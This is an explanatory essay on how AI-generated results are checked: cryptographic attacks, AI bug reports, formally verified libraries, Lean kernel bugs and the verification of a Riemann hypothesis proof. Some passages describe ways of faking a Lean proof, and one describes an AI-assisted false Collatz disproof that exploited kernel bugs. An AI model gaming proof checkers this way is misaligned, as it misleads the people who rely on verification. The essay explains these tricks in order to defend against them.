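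A more serious possibility is that one step of the attack works only on small keys, perhaps because they leave so few possibilities that a guess often succeeds. The attack would then fail above some size, and tests on smaller keys would not reveal this. A demonstration at reduced size therefore shows that the steps of the attack work together to recover real keys, and it measures how the required computation grows over the sizes tested, but only the mathematics can justify the claim about full-size keys. A sceptic can learn more from the demonstration by asking for a prediction of the computation needed at the next size up before anybody runs the attack at that size.

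Anthropic announced a second attack in the same post, on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. AES scrambles its input in ten or more rounds, and the attack works on a version with some of the rounds removed, according to a summary in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Designers add rounds so that attacks on a few of them do not work on the full cipher. An outsider who confirms the attack therefore learns something about the cipher's safety margin, but has no reason to think that full AES is broken.

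Ivezic reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. They already knew the scheme in detail, so they needed less time than an outside referee to assess the attack. They also had the strongest motive to find a mistake in it, so their decision is good evidence that the attack works. Withdrawal harmed no users, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Larger keys might have restored the lost strength, but they would probably have made HAWK much less appealing in a competition where size and speed count.

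Cryptographers have since judged another Anthropic result. In November 2026 they called it real but theoretical, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026), and Yael Tauman Kalai of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would not threaten today's encryption. CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, now exists to separate real breaks from false alarms. By 1 December it had published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, the branch to which HAWK belongs.

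### AI bug reports

Maintainers of free software receive far more AI results than cryptographers do, and many of the early ones were worthless. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In a 2025 post, *Death by a thousand slops*, he estimated that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI-generated junk. Only about one in twenty of all reports, whether from people or AI, had described a real vulnerability. The reports were often long and well written, so someone had to read them closely before rejecting them. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

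A working test case changes the odds. It is an input, or a short program, that makes the fault appear when the maintainer runs it. Suppose that 5% of reports are right, that 90% of the right ones include a test case that works, and that one wrong report in 200 includes something that appears to work. Then

P(right, given a working test) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.95) ≈ 0.90

These numbers are invented, except for the 5%, but they show how much a test can help when the starting estimate is poor. The false acceptance rate isn't zero, because the test itself can cause a crash, for example by passing the library a value that the library's documentation forbids.

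By late 2026 at least one maintainer was receiving reports of a very different quality. The developer who goes by pancake maintains radare2, a tool for examining compiled programs that has over a million lines of code. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he signed the project up for Anthropic's free scanning service in October and received 372 reports two weeks later. Each came with a test case and a crash log. He could test every report, and he spotted no false positives.

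If those reports are typical of what the service sends out, the share of false ones is probably below 0.8%, since at any higher rate the chance of at least one false report in 372 would be over 95%. However, they come from one project and one system, which builds and runs the program and confirms each fault before reporting it. This check may account for much of the improvement since curl's experience. A maintainer who receives a report from a stranger using a chatbot should still expect a rate of false reports closer to curl's.

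Other figures from 2026 are larger or better known, but they measure different things:

| Figure | Who counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries, February | Anthropic | Flaws that the finder reported |
| 271 fixes in Firefox 150, April | Mozilla | Flaws that the maintainers thought worth fixing |
| 372 reports on radare2 with no false positives, November | radare2's maintainer | Reports that the maintainer tested |

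The first figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), and pancake cites the second. A shipped fix is better evidence than the finder's own count of flaws, because the maintainers had to agree that something needed changing. But without the number of reports Mozilla rejected, nobody can use the 271 fixes to calculate how often the AI was right. Of the three figures, only the one for radare2 is a proportion.

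Once a test case works, the maintainer knows that the fault exists in that version of the program. They still have to find out how serious it is and whether an attacker could reach it. A crash may be harmless if the faulty function only receives data the program itself produced, but an attacker may be able to exploit it if the function reads files from the internet. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know how people use the software, and finding that out can take much longer than running the test.

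A test case is weaker evidence of a bug when the program doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that run smoothly but break implicit rules about what they should do. Suppose a shop's software rounds refunds up when the shop's policy is to round them down. A test can show that a customer received a cent too much, but only someone who knows the policy can tell that this is a bug. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs because they look for crashes and similar failures. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with AI, and the simplest worked best.

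Correct reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. One person maintains Radare2 as a hobby, and its rules call for a fix within 24 hours of learning of a vulnerability. According to pancake, the Firefox fixes took over 100 developers roughly two months. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reported in August that even Microsoft struggled to repair its products as fast as an AI model found faults in them.

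### Claims that no flaw exists

One input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but passing tests can't prove that a program has no flaws, because there are far too many inputs to try. A program that reads 16 bytes has 2^128 possible inputs. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

Testing does support a weaker conclusion. If *n* randomly chosen inputs cause no failure, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/*n* of all inputs of that kind would cause one. After 3 million clean tests, the failure rate is probably below one in a million. This is reassuring about ordinary use but much less so about security, because attackers search for the rare input that causes a failure rather than choosing inputs at random.

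An AI reviewer's report that it found no flaws has a similar weakness. Before the October scan, pancake had already used an OpenAI tool on radare2 and fixed everything it found, on top of years of conventional testing. Anthropic's system still found 372 more faults. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that engineers working on the Monad blockchain, while trying to prove parts of the software correct, found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. If a capable model finds no flaws in a piece of software, that should count as only weak evidence that there are none until somebody has measured how much the model misses.

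One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to have two reviewers search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 25 of the first one's 40, or 62.5%. If the second reviewer also found 62.5% of all the flaws, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. Together the two have found 65, which leaves about 15. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss different things. Two AI models with similar training may both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, and more flaws would then remain than estimated.

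### The 123 verified libraries

Mathematical proof can rule out a flaw where testing can't. The prover states a property that the program should have and proves that it holds for every permitted input, and a proof checker confirms each step. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that such proof had long been the gold standard for software but too expensive for almost everyone. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem.

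The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs to see whether it fails. Each library has one or more harnesses, small programs that pass the inputs to some of its functions. Fuzzing had tried many inputs, but for 239 of these harnesses, Claude proved that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code) (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

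The proofs total about 180 million lines of code for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines per compiled program. While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These discoveries may be the most persuasive evidence that the work was worth doing, since the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz exists to catch such errors.

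What Claude proved is narrower than "123 libraries have no flaws":

| Within the proofs | Outside them |
|---|---|
| Functions that the 239 harnesses call | All other functions in the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong output that no assertion catches |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same libraries compiled for other processors, or running several threads at once |

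*Pre-QED* (2026), which calls this approach OSS-Verify, explains that the harnesses determine how much a proof is worth. Some harnesses compress a file, decompress it and check that the original comes back, and a proof about one of these shows that compression loses nothing. If a harness only calls the decompression function, the proof shows that the function doesn't crash, but the function could still return the wrong text. *Pre-QED* questions whether harnesses written for fuzzing are a good basis for proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue more broadly that AI-written proofs are very good at exposing bugs but don't yet show whether a program is correct. Both work for a company that sells verification, but the table above supports their claim.

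The proofs also cover only code compiled for RISC-V processors. Because they apply to the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. On 30 October, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first proof to cover the whole run of a standard x86 program under Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). That proof covers a single program, so most users of the 123 libraries still run code that neither result covers.

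A proof also relies on a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. If real hardware behaves differently, the program can fail even though the proof is valid. A post quoted on jmason.ie (2026) describes an attempt to break a program with a verified core, using a fuzzer and Claude. Errors were very hard to find, but the attempt eventually uncovered two, both outside the proofs. One allowed an attacker to make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the supporting software, which every proof had assumed to be correct.

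It still makes sense to test software after proving it correct, because testing can check assumptions the proof relies on, such as whether real compilers and memory behave as modeled. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that checks certificates inside Linux. Its developers fuzzed both it and an unverified counterpart by running them on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. They found five of the unverified program's known bugs, including two that no other method had revealed, while Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The developers acknowledge that fuzzing adds nothing to the proof itself.

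## Checking that a formal proof is valid

Rocq checked the proofs about the 123 libraries, and Lean checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs are only as reliable as these programs, and both programs have had bugs that made them accept false proofs. Lean's developers have described the 2026 bugs and their fixes in detail, so a specialist can judge how far to trust a successful Lean check.

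### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are both pieces of code. A proof of "P and Q" is a proof of P paired with a proof of Q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The claim "if P and Q, then Q and P" therefore has a very short proof:

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Here *h* stands for any proof of "P and Q". The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step, works outwards from the smallest pieces:

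| Piece | What it proves | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | P and Q | This is the assumption |
| `h.2` | Q | The second half of a proof of "P and Q" proves Q |
| `h.1` | P | The first half proves P |
| `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | Q and P | A proof of Q paired with a proof of P proves "Q and P" |
| The whole line | If P and Q, then Q and P | A function from proofs of A to proofs of B proves "if A, then B" |

If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` by mistake, the kernel would have rejected it, because that pair proves "P and Q" and the claim is "Q and P". The kernel applies the same rules whether P and Q are about prime numbers or the shape of space.

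Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this form. People and AI systems mostly write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean to search for a proof. Lean's home page gives the formula for the sum of a geometric series as an example:

(*x* − 1)(1 + *x* + *x*² + … + *x*^(*n*−1)) = *x*^*n* − 1

The proof is a single line that starts an induction on *n* and leaves each case to an automatic search. Lean's front end runs the search, writes out the full proof and passes it to the kernel. The search program may have bugs or a careless or dishonest author, but as long as the kernel works, a bad search produces either no proof or one that the kernel rejects.

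A fully written-out proof is therefore a certificate, like the factors of RSA-896, and nobody has to read it to check it. Reading Alpöge's proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checking program took just over three minutes.

### Axioms and "sorry"

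The kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so every proof has to start from something that nobody proves. Ordinary mathematics in Lean starts from its built-in rules and three axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups related objects together, related objects become equal. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour.
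- `Classical.choice`: if a collection isn't empty, one may take a member of it without saying how to find one.

Most mathematicians use all three without noticing.

An author who hasn't yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and counts the gap as an extra axiom. A command that prints a theorem's axioms will reveal the gap, even if the theorem depends on it only indirectly through another file. Authors can also declare their own axioms. Someone who declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can "prove" it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof because the hypothesis follows from itself.

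Jason Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat archive, could imagine a good proof that takes one important earlier result as an extra axiom because the result is too hard to formalise. But Rute thought each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. By that rule of thumb, a proof with five is 32 times as hard to trust, and few people would bother to examine it.

The list of axioms can expose a fake proof that looks convincing on the screen. The editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem when Lean accepts its proof. In September 2026, Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits showed them next to a "proof" of Fermat's last theorem only a few lines long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) explains that it exploited a mismatch between two parts of Lean in how they extract a piece of a string of text. Under Lean's logical definition,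 a piece taken from an extremely distant position is empty, but Lean's compiled code returned the entire string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

The kernel had no bug. The proof used an option that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, and this option adds an axiom. The printed list of axioms had four entries instead of three, so anyone who looked at it would have known something was wrong.

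### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard explained on his blog, Xena, how to interpret a claim that someone has checked a theorem in Lean. He proposed asking four questions. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Answering the first question requires a person who understands the mathematics, but software can do most of the checking for the other three.

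Buzzard pointed out that nobody had yet run all these tests on many of OpenAI's October papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Until somebody runs them, the Lean code that comes with a paper is weaker evidence than a passed Lean check would be.

How many checks a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may contain code meant to mislead. The blue marks are enough for everyday work with honest proofs. The manual treats any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious and recommends the strictest checks for it. This rule is sensible because the strict checks are a small burden compared with the harm of believing a false theorem, even though Joachim Breitner, who writes proof checkers for the organisation that develops Lean, has yet to see an AI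 agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes the apparent cases as publicity stunts.

### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a proof, it translates every file and passes the results to the kernel. Someone other than the author should run the compilation, because files may be missing or may work only on the author's machine.

The first very large test was Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem, announced on 4 September 2026. An internal model wrote it in 11 days. The code followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument and covered only prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formalisation by other people covered the smaller odd primes, so the two together proved the whole theorem.

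Buzzard was well placed to check it, since he was leading a five-year, £1 million project to formalise a more modern proof of the same theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because Lean files can run programs while they compile and an AI-written one could in principle delete his files. The compilation quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

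The code compiled on that machine. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code has over 13.4 million lines and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, so an average line of the Fermat code took between three and four times as long to compile as an average line of Mathlib. Few mathematicians have a machine that can repeat this check, and Buzzard had to borrow his from the company whose work he was checking. Borrowing it matters little as long as other people can repeat the run on their own hardware.

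The successful check hardly changed Buzzard's opinion of the theorem. He had already said he was 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, so even a perfect check could add only a tenth of a percentage point. He did learn how much mathematics an AI system could now formalise. The same kind of check had to raise confidence much further for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since every earlier attempt had failed.

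### Confirming what the code proves

Code can compile and still prove something other than the theorem in its title. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an AI system redefined "prime" to mean "greater than 1" somewhere in a million lines of code, the conjecture would become trivial, because every even number above 2 is the sum of 2 and another number greater than 1 (100 = 2 + 98). The final theorem would still look right, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

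Rute mentions an even simpler trick, in which the author puts contradictory assumptions above the theorem, where a reader may overlook them. Lean adds them to the statement without warning, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A malicious file can also turn off the kernel for part of the proof with a setting meant for debugging. All of these tricks would be hard to find by reading 13 million lines.

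A tool called comparator finds them automatically. It needs two files. The challenge file contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` where the proof should be, and the solution file contains the AI's proof. According to the copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data.
2. It confirms that every definition used in the challenge's statement is identical in the solution.
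3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the exported proof to the kernel again, away from the AI's own code.

The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's directory of software packages, permit only the three standard axioms. Comparator would reject a proof that redefined "prime", because it compares the definitions, and one that added a hidden assumption, because that changes the statement. Turning off the kernel would not get an invalid proof accepted, because comparator checks the exported proof from scratch.

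Someone still has to write the challenge file and make sure it states the intended theorem. But for a theorem about familiar objects, that file may be a few lines long, and a person only has to judge those lines.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even a proof that passes these tests is worthless if the kernel wrongly accepts it. The claim that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" was still on Lean's home page in June 2026, but by the end of July it was plainly too strong.

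The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

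The disproof was false. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced it to two unrelated bugs. The bug in the kernel concerned nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. If none of the original type's parts used a parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary version before checking it. An author could hide a nonsensical expression in that parameter and use it to prove a contradiction.

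Nanoda did check that parameter, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had a different gap. When a proof extracted one component from a larger object, that version did not check the larger object's type. The expression hidden where the kernel did not check was of exactly the kind that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Nanoda's bug had been public for a week by then, and Nanoda's developers had already fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

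It was one of several kernel bugs that people found with AI that summer. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another, which Patrick Hulin discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. It could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it could not affect comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in security and found several more bugs.

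These bugs were hard to trigger by accident. Triggering the Collatz bug required a program that sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's front end would have caught the error. Some people proposed restricting such programs. De Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker could write the compiled file directly and skip the front end. He insists that the kernel must reject bad input on its own.

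### Whether several checkers are better than one

Using several checkers helps only if they fail on different proofs. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) listed four independent kernels and argued that disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone. By December, according to Breitner, a public testing site had 36 checkers.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written just after the Collatz episode, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. A proof assistant also has to store entire proofs so that other programs can check them, which takes a great deal of memory. Paulson considers this a heavy burden for a backup that may also fail.

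Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every bug Selsam had found. This weakens Paulson's objection, although Selsam was looking for faults and nobody had announced a false theorem that relied on them. De Moura also argues that the Collatz disproof supports using several checkers, because it needed two separate bugs to succeed. That is fair, but users have to keep all their checkers up to date, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

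Suppose, with invented numbers, that two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000. Both will accept only one in a million if their bugs are unrelated and false proofs arise by accident, but one in 1,000 if they contain the same faulty code, in which case the second checker adds nothing. When one fault makes several seemingly separate checks fail together, it is called a shared failure. For example, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types was translated from the kernel's. Neither figure applies if somebody deliberately searches for a false proof that both checkers accept, because they need to find only one.

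Paulson's second complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds recursive data types and functions outside its kernel, from a few simple axioms, so mistakes in that work can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles data types itself, and the Collatz bug was in the code that does so. Paulson wasn't sure why systems like Lean couldn't follow Isabelle's example. In August, Breitner announced a tool that partly does this. It constructs every kind of Lean data type from a handful of basic ones and proves that the results behave as they should.

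### Verified checkers and what their proofs assume

Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the attempt had already exposed one bug. But in August 2026 his consistency proof did not yet cover data types, where the Collatz bug was.

Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went along. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude as it wrote another checker, con-leche, together with a proof about the program as a whole. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean began to include con-leche in October. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

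The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Reason to accept it |
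|---|---|
| The set theory used in the model is consistent | Mathematicians have long used set theory without finding a contradiction |
| Lean's official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche | Other kernels can check the same proof |
| Lean's compiler and runtime run con-leche correctly | Con-ron, a translation into the language Rust, uses a different compiler and runtime |

Nobody can avoid the first assumption entirely, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Any proof that the system is consistent has to rely on assumptions from outside the system.

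Thomas Hales of the University of Pittsburgh offers some reassurance about Lean's logic in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Formalising the proof took about 20 years of human work. Hales writes that he values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. Lean rests on type theory rather than the set theory most mathematicians learn. Both arose in response to a paradox Bertrand Russell found in 1901, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Type theory makes such a set impossible to write down.

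Hales relies on a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that mathematics can be translated between type theory and set theory. Translating type theory into set theory requires the extra assumption that there are certain infinite sets too large for the usual axioms to supply. If that assumption is safe, a mathematician who trusts set theory has little reason to distrust the logic behind Lean. But Werner's translation covers one version of type theory, and con-leche's proof uses a model that Carneiro made for Lean's version. A program can also have bugs even if its logic is sound. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, and no theorem about type theory would have prevented it.

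Using the official kernel to check con-leche's consistency proof is somewhat circular, since con-leche exists partly to guard against bugs in that kernel. But the circularity would matter only if con-leche had a flaw and the false proof of its consistency also happened to exploit a kernel bug.

Faults in the compiler and runtime are a more practical worry. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes had Claude run more than 105 million trials on a compression library written in Lean, which exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. Con-leche's proof assumes that this runtime works correctly. A false proof that exploited such an error would probably fail in con-ron, because the same error is unlikely to exist in Rust's runtime. Lean now has a "paranoid" mode that runs con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, along with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

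The current way of running external checkers has trouble with the largest proofs. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and members of the community have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says this approach won't scale to that size.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's release gave the new checkers their hardest test within weeks. His proof consisted of 175,187 modules, or separate files. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began checking it on 20 November and published the results as they arrived. By 22:05 UTC that evening they stood as follows:

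| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| List the axioms | The three standard ones only | |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical | |
| Lean's kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
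| con-leche, comparing the statements | All five theorems matched | |
| lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all | Finished about 21:55 |
| comparator | Statements and axioms matched; no kernel verdict yet | Still running |
| Lean's default and paranoid kernels, on the exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running |

Threads are calculations that a machine runs in parallel. The official kernel can use only one at a time, so its runs on the exported proof took much longer than con-leche's.

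Some checks stopped without a verdict. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's normal step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean also stopped because they didn't support one data type in the proof, though a newer con-leche did. A checker that stops early has neither found an error nor accepted the proof, so these cases don't count against the proof, and Sutherland was right to report them separately.

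The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug behind Ilunga's fake proof of Fermat's last theorem. That trick would have added a fourth axiom to the three listed for this proof, so the list rules it out.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November. In a post on the Lean community blog, they answered Buzzard's four questions in turn. The formal statement was Mathlib's own, which experts had already vetted. Everyone who had compiled the code had obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools had matched the theorem to the trusted statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof.

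The statement listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. This is hard to reconcile with *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), which reported that neither the default nor the paranoid kernel had accepted or rejected the full export by the morning of 22 November. Comparator's kernel runs on the main proof were also unfinished. The communities may have meant the official kernel's acceptance of each module, which Sutherland had recorded on the first day, or a run that Maier hadn't seen.

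The gap was probably not a serious weakness. By Maier's account, con-ron had by then accepted the proof as well, and no checker had rejected it. Comparator had also finished a full run on Robin's inequality, which volunteers had derived from Alpöge's theorem. The inequality bounds the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero. But Buzzard was waiting for comparator to finish checking the main proof, and a cautious mathematician could reasonably have waited a few days too.

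Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. A sceptic might worry more that a single fault in Claude could have affected all the evidence, but the official kernel and nanoda are older than con-leche and have other authors. Sutherland also published the exported proof, his logs and the commands for repeating the checks. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the export without using an AI system.

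Rubinstein finished his own checks on 21 November, with no errors from the compiler, Lean's kernel or nanoda. His account does not record how the slow runs on the original export ended. Those runs mattered less after 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a compact edition of the proof alongside the readable edition they had made with Claude. The compact edition proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines and 794 modules. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in paranoid mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, including the two that had not finished checking the original. He could not use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland ran comparator with the sandbox and got the same result.

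The theorems cover less than some headlines implied. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among the possible remainders on division by a fixed number. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a statement about much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

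Anyone who wants to apply the result has to check which version of the hypothesis they need. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge's theorem proves. Christopher Hooley's 1967 argument for Artin's conjecture, which is about the remainders left when powers of a number are divided by a prime, needs the hypothesis for another family of functions that Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover.

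## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

Alpöge's proof used a formal statement that experts had already vetted. Many AI proofs come with a new statement, also written by an AI system. Lean can confirm that such a proof is valid, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper or headline. If they differ, even a flawless proof does not establish the original theorem. Someone who understands the mathematics has to compare the formal statement with the claim.

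### A false version of Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, gives a formal version that compiles and at first glance looks right. It reads as follows, piece by piece:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Use the definitions in Lean's shared library |
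| `def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=` | Give this name to the statement that follows, without proving it |
| `∀ a b c n : ℕ` | For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* |
| `n ≥ 3 →` | If *n* is at least 3, then |
| `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` | *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* does not equal *c*^*n* |

Mathematicians disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, but in Lean it is. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Requiring *a* and *b* to be greater than 0 would fix it.

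A working kernel will never accept a proof of this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Sonny gives three small examples in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*. One file proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, so all its numbers are equal. Another proves it after redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. The last leaves out the rule that a prime must be at least 2, and proves that 1 is prime. All three compiled, used no suspicious axioms and passed two separate checkers. Comparator would accept them too if the trusted challenge file contained the same definitions, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

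Many authors can't check the formal statement themselves. Rute observed in December 2025 that AI could often convert mathematicians' written proofs to Lean, and that people who didn't know Lean well were especially likely to use it for this. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) warned that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized."

### How much there is to read

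The Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, where the zeta function is called `riemannZeta`. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The line writes those negative even numbers as −2 times *n* + 1, rather than −2 times *n*, because the natural number *n* can be 0. The line excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

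A number theorist can check the formal statement in a minute, as long as `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. Its definition comes from Mathlib, where people reviewed it and used it to prove known theorems, such as Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems in those proofs.

Other famous statements need far more new code. The Hodge conjecture, a prize problem in geometry, relies on ideas that Mathlib doesn't yet define. According to Buzzard, a formal statement of it proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Any definition in that code could contain a mistake like the one about zero.

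The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because an AI company, Axiom, has already announced a formal proof. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers. According to the classification, each finite simple group belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

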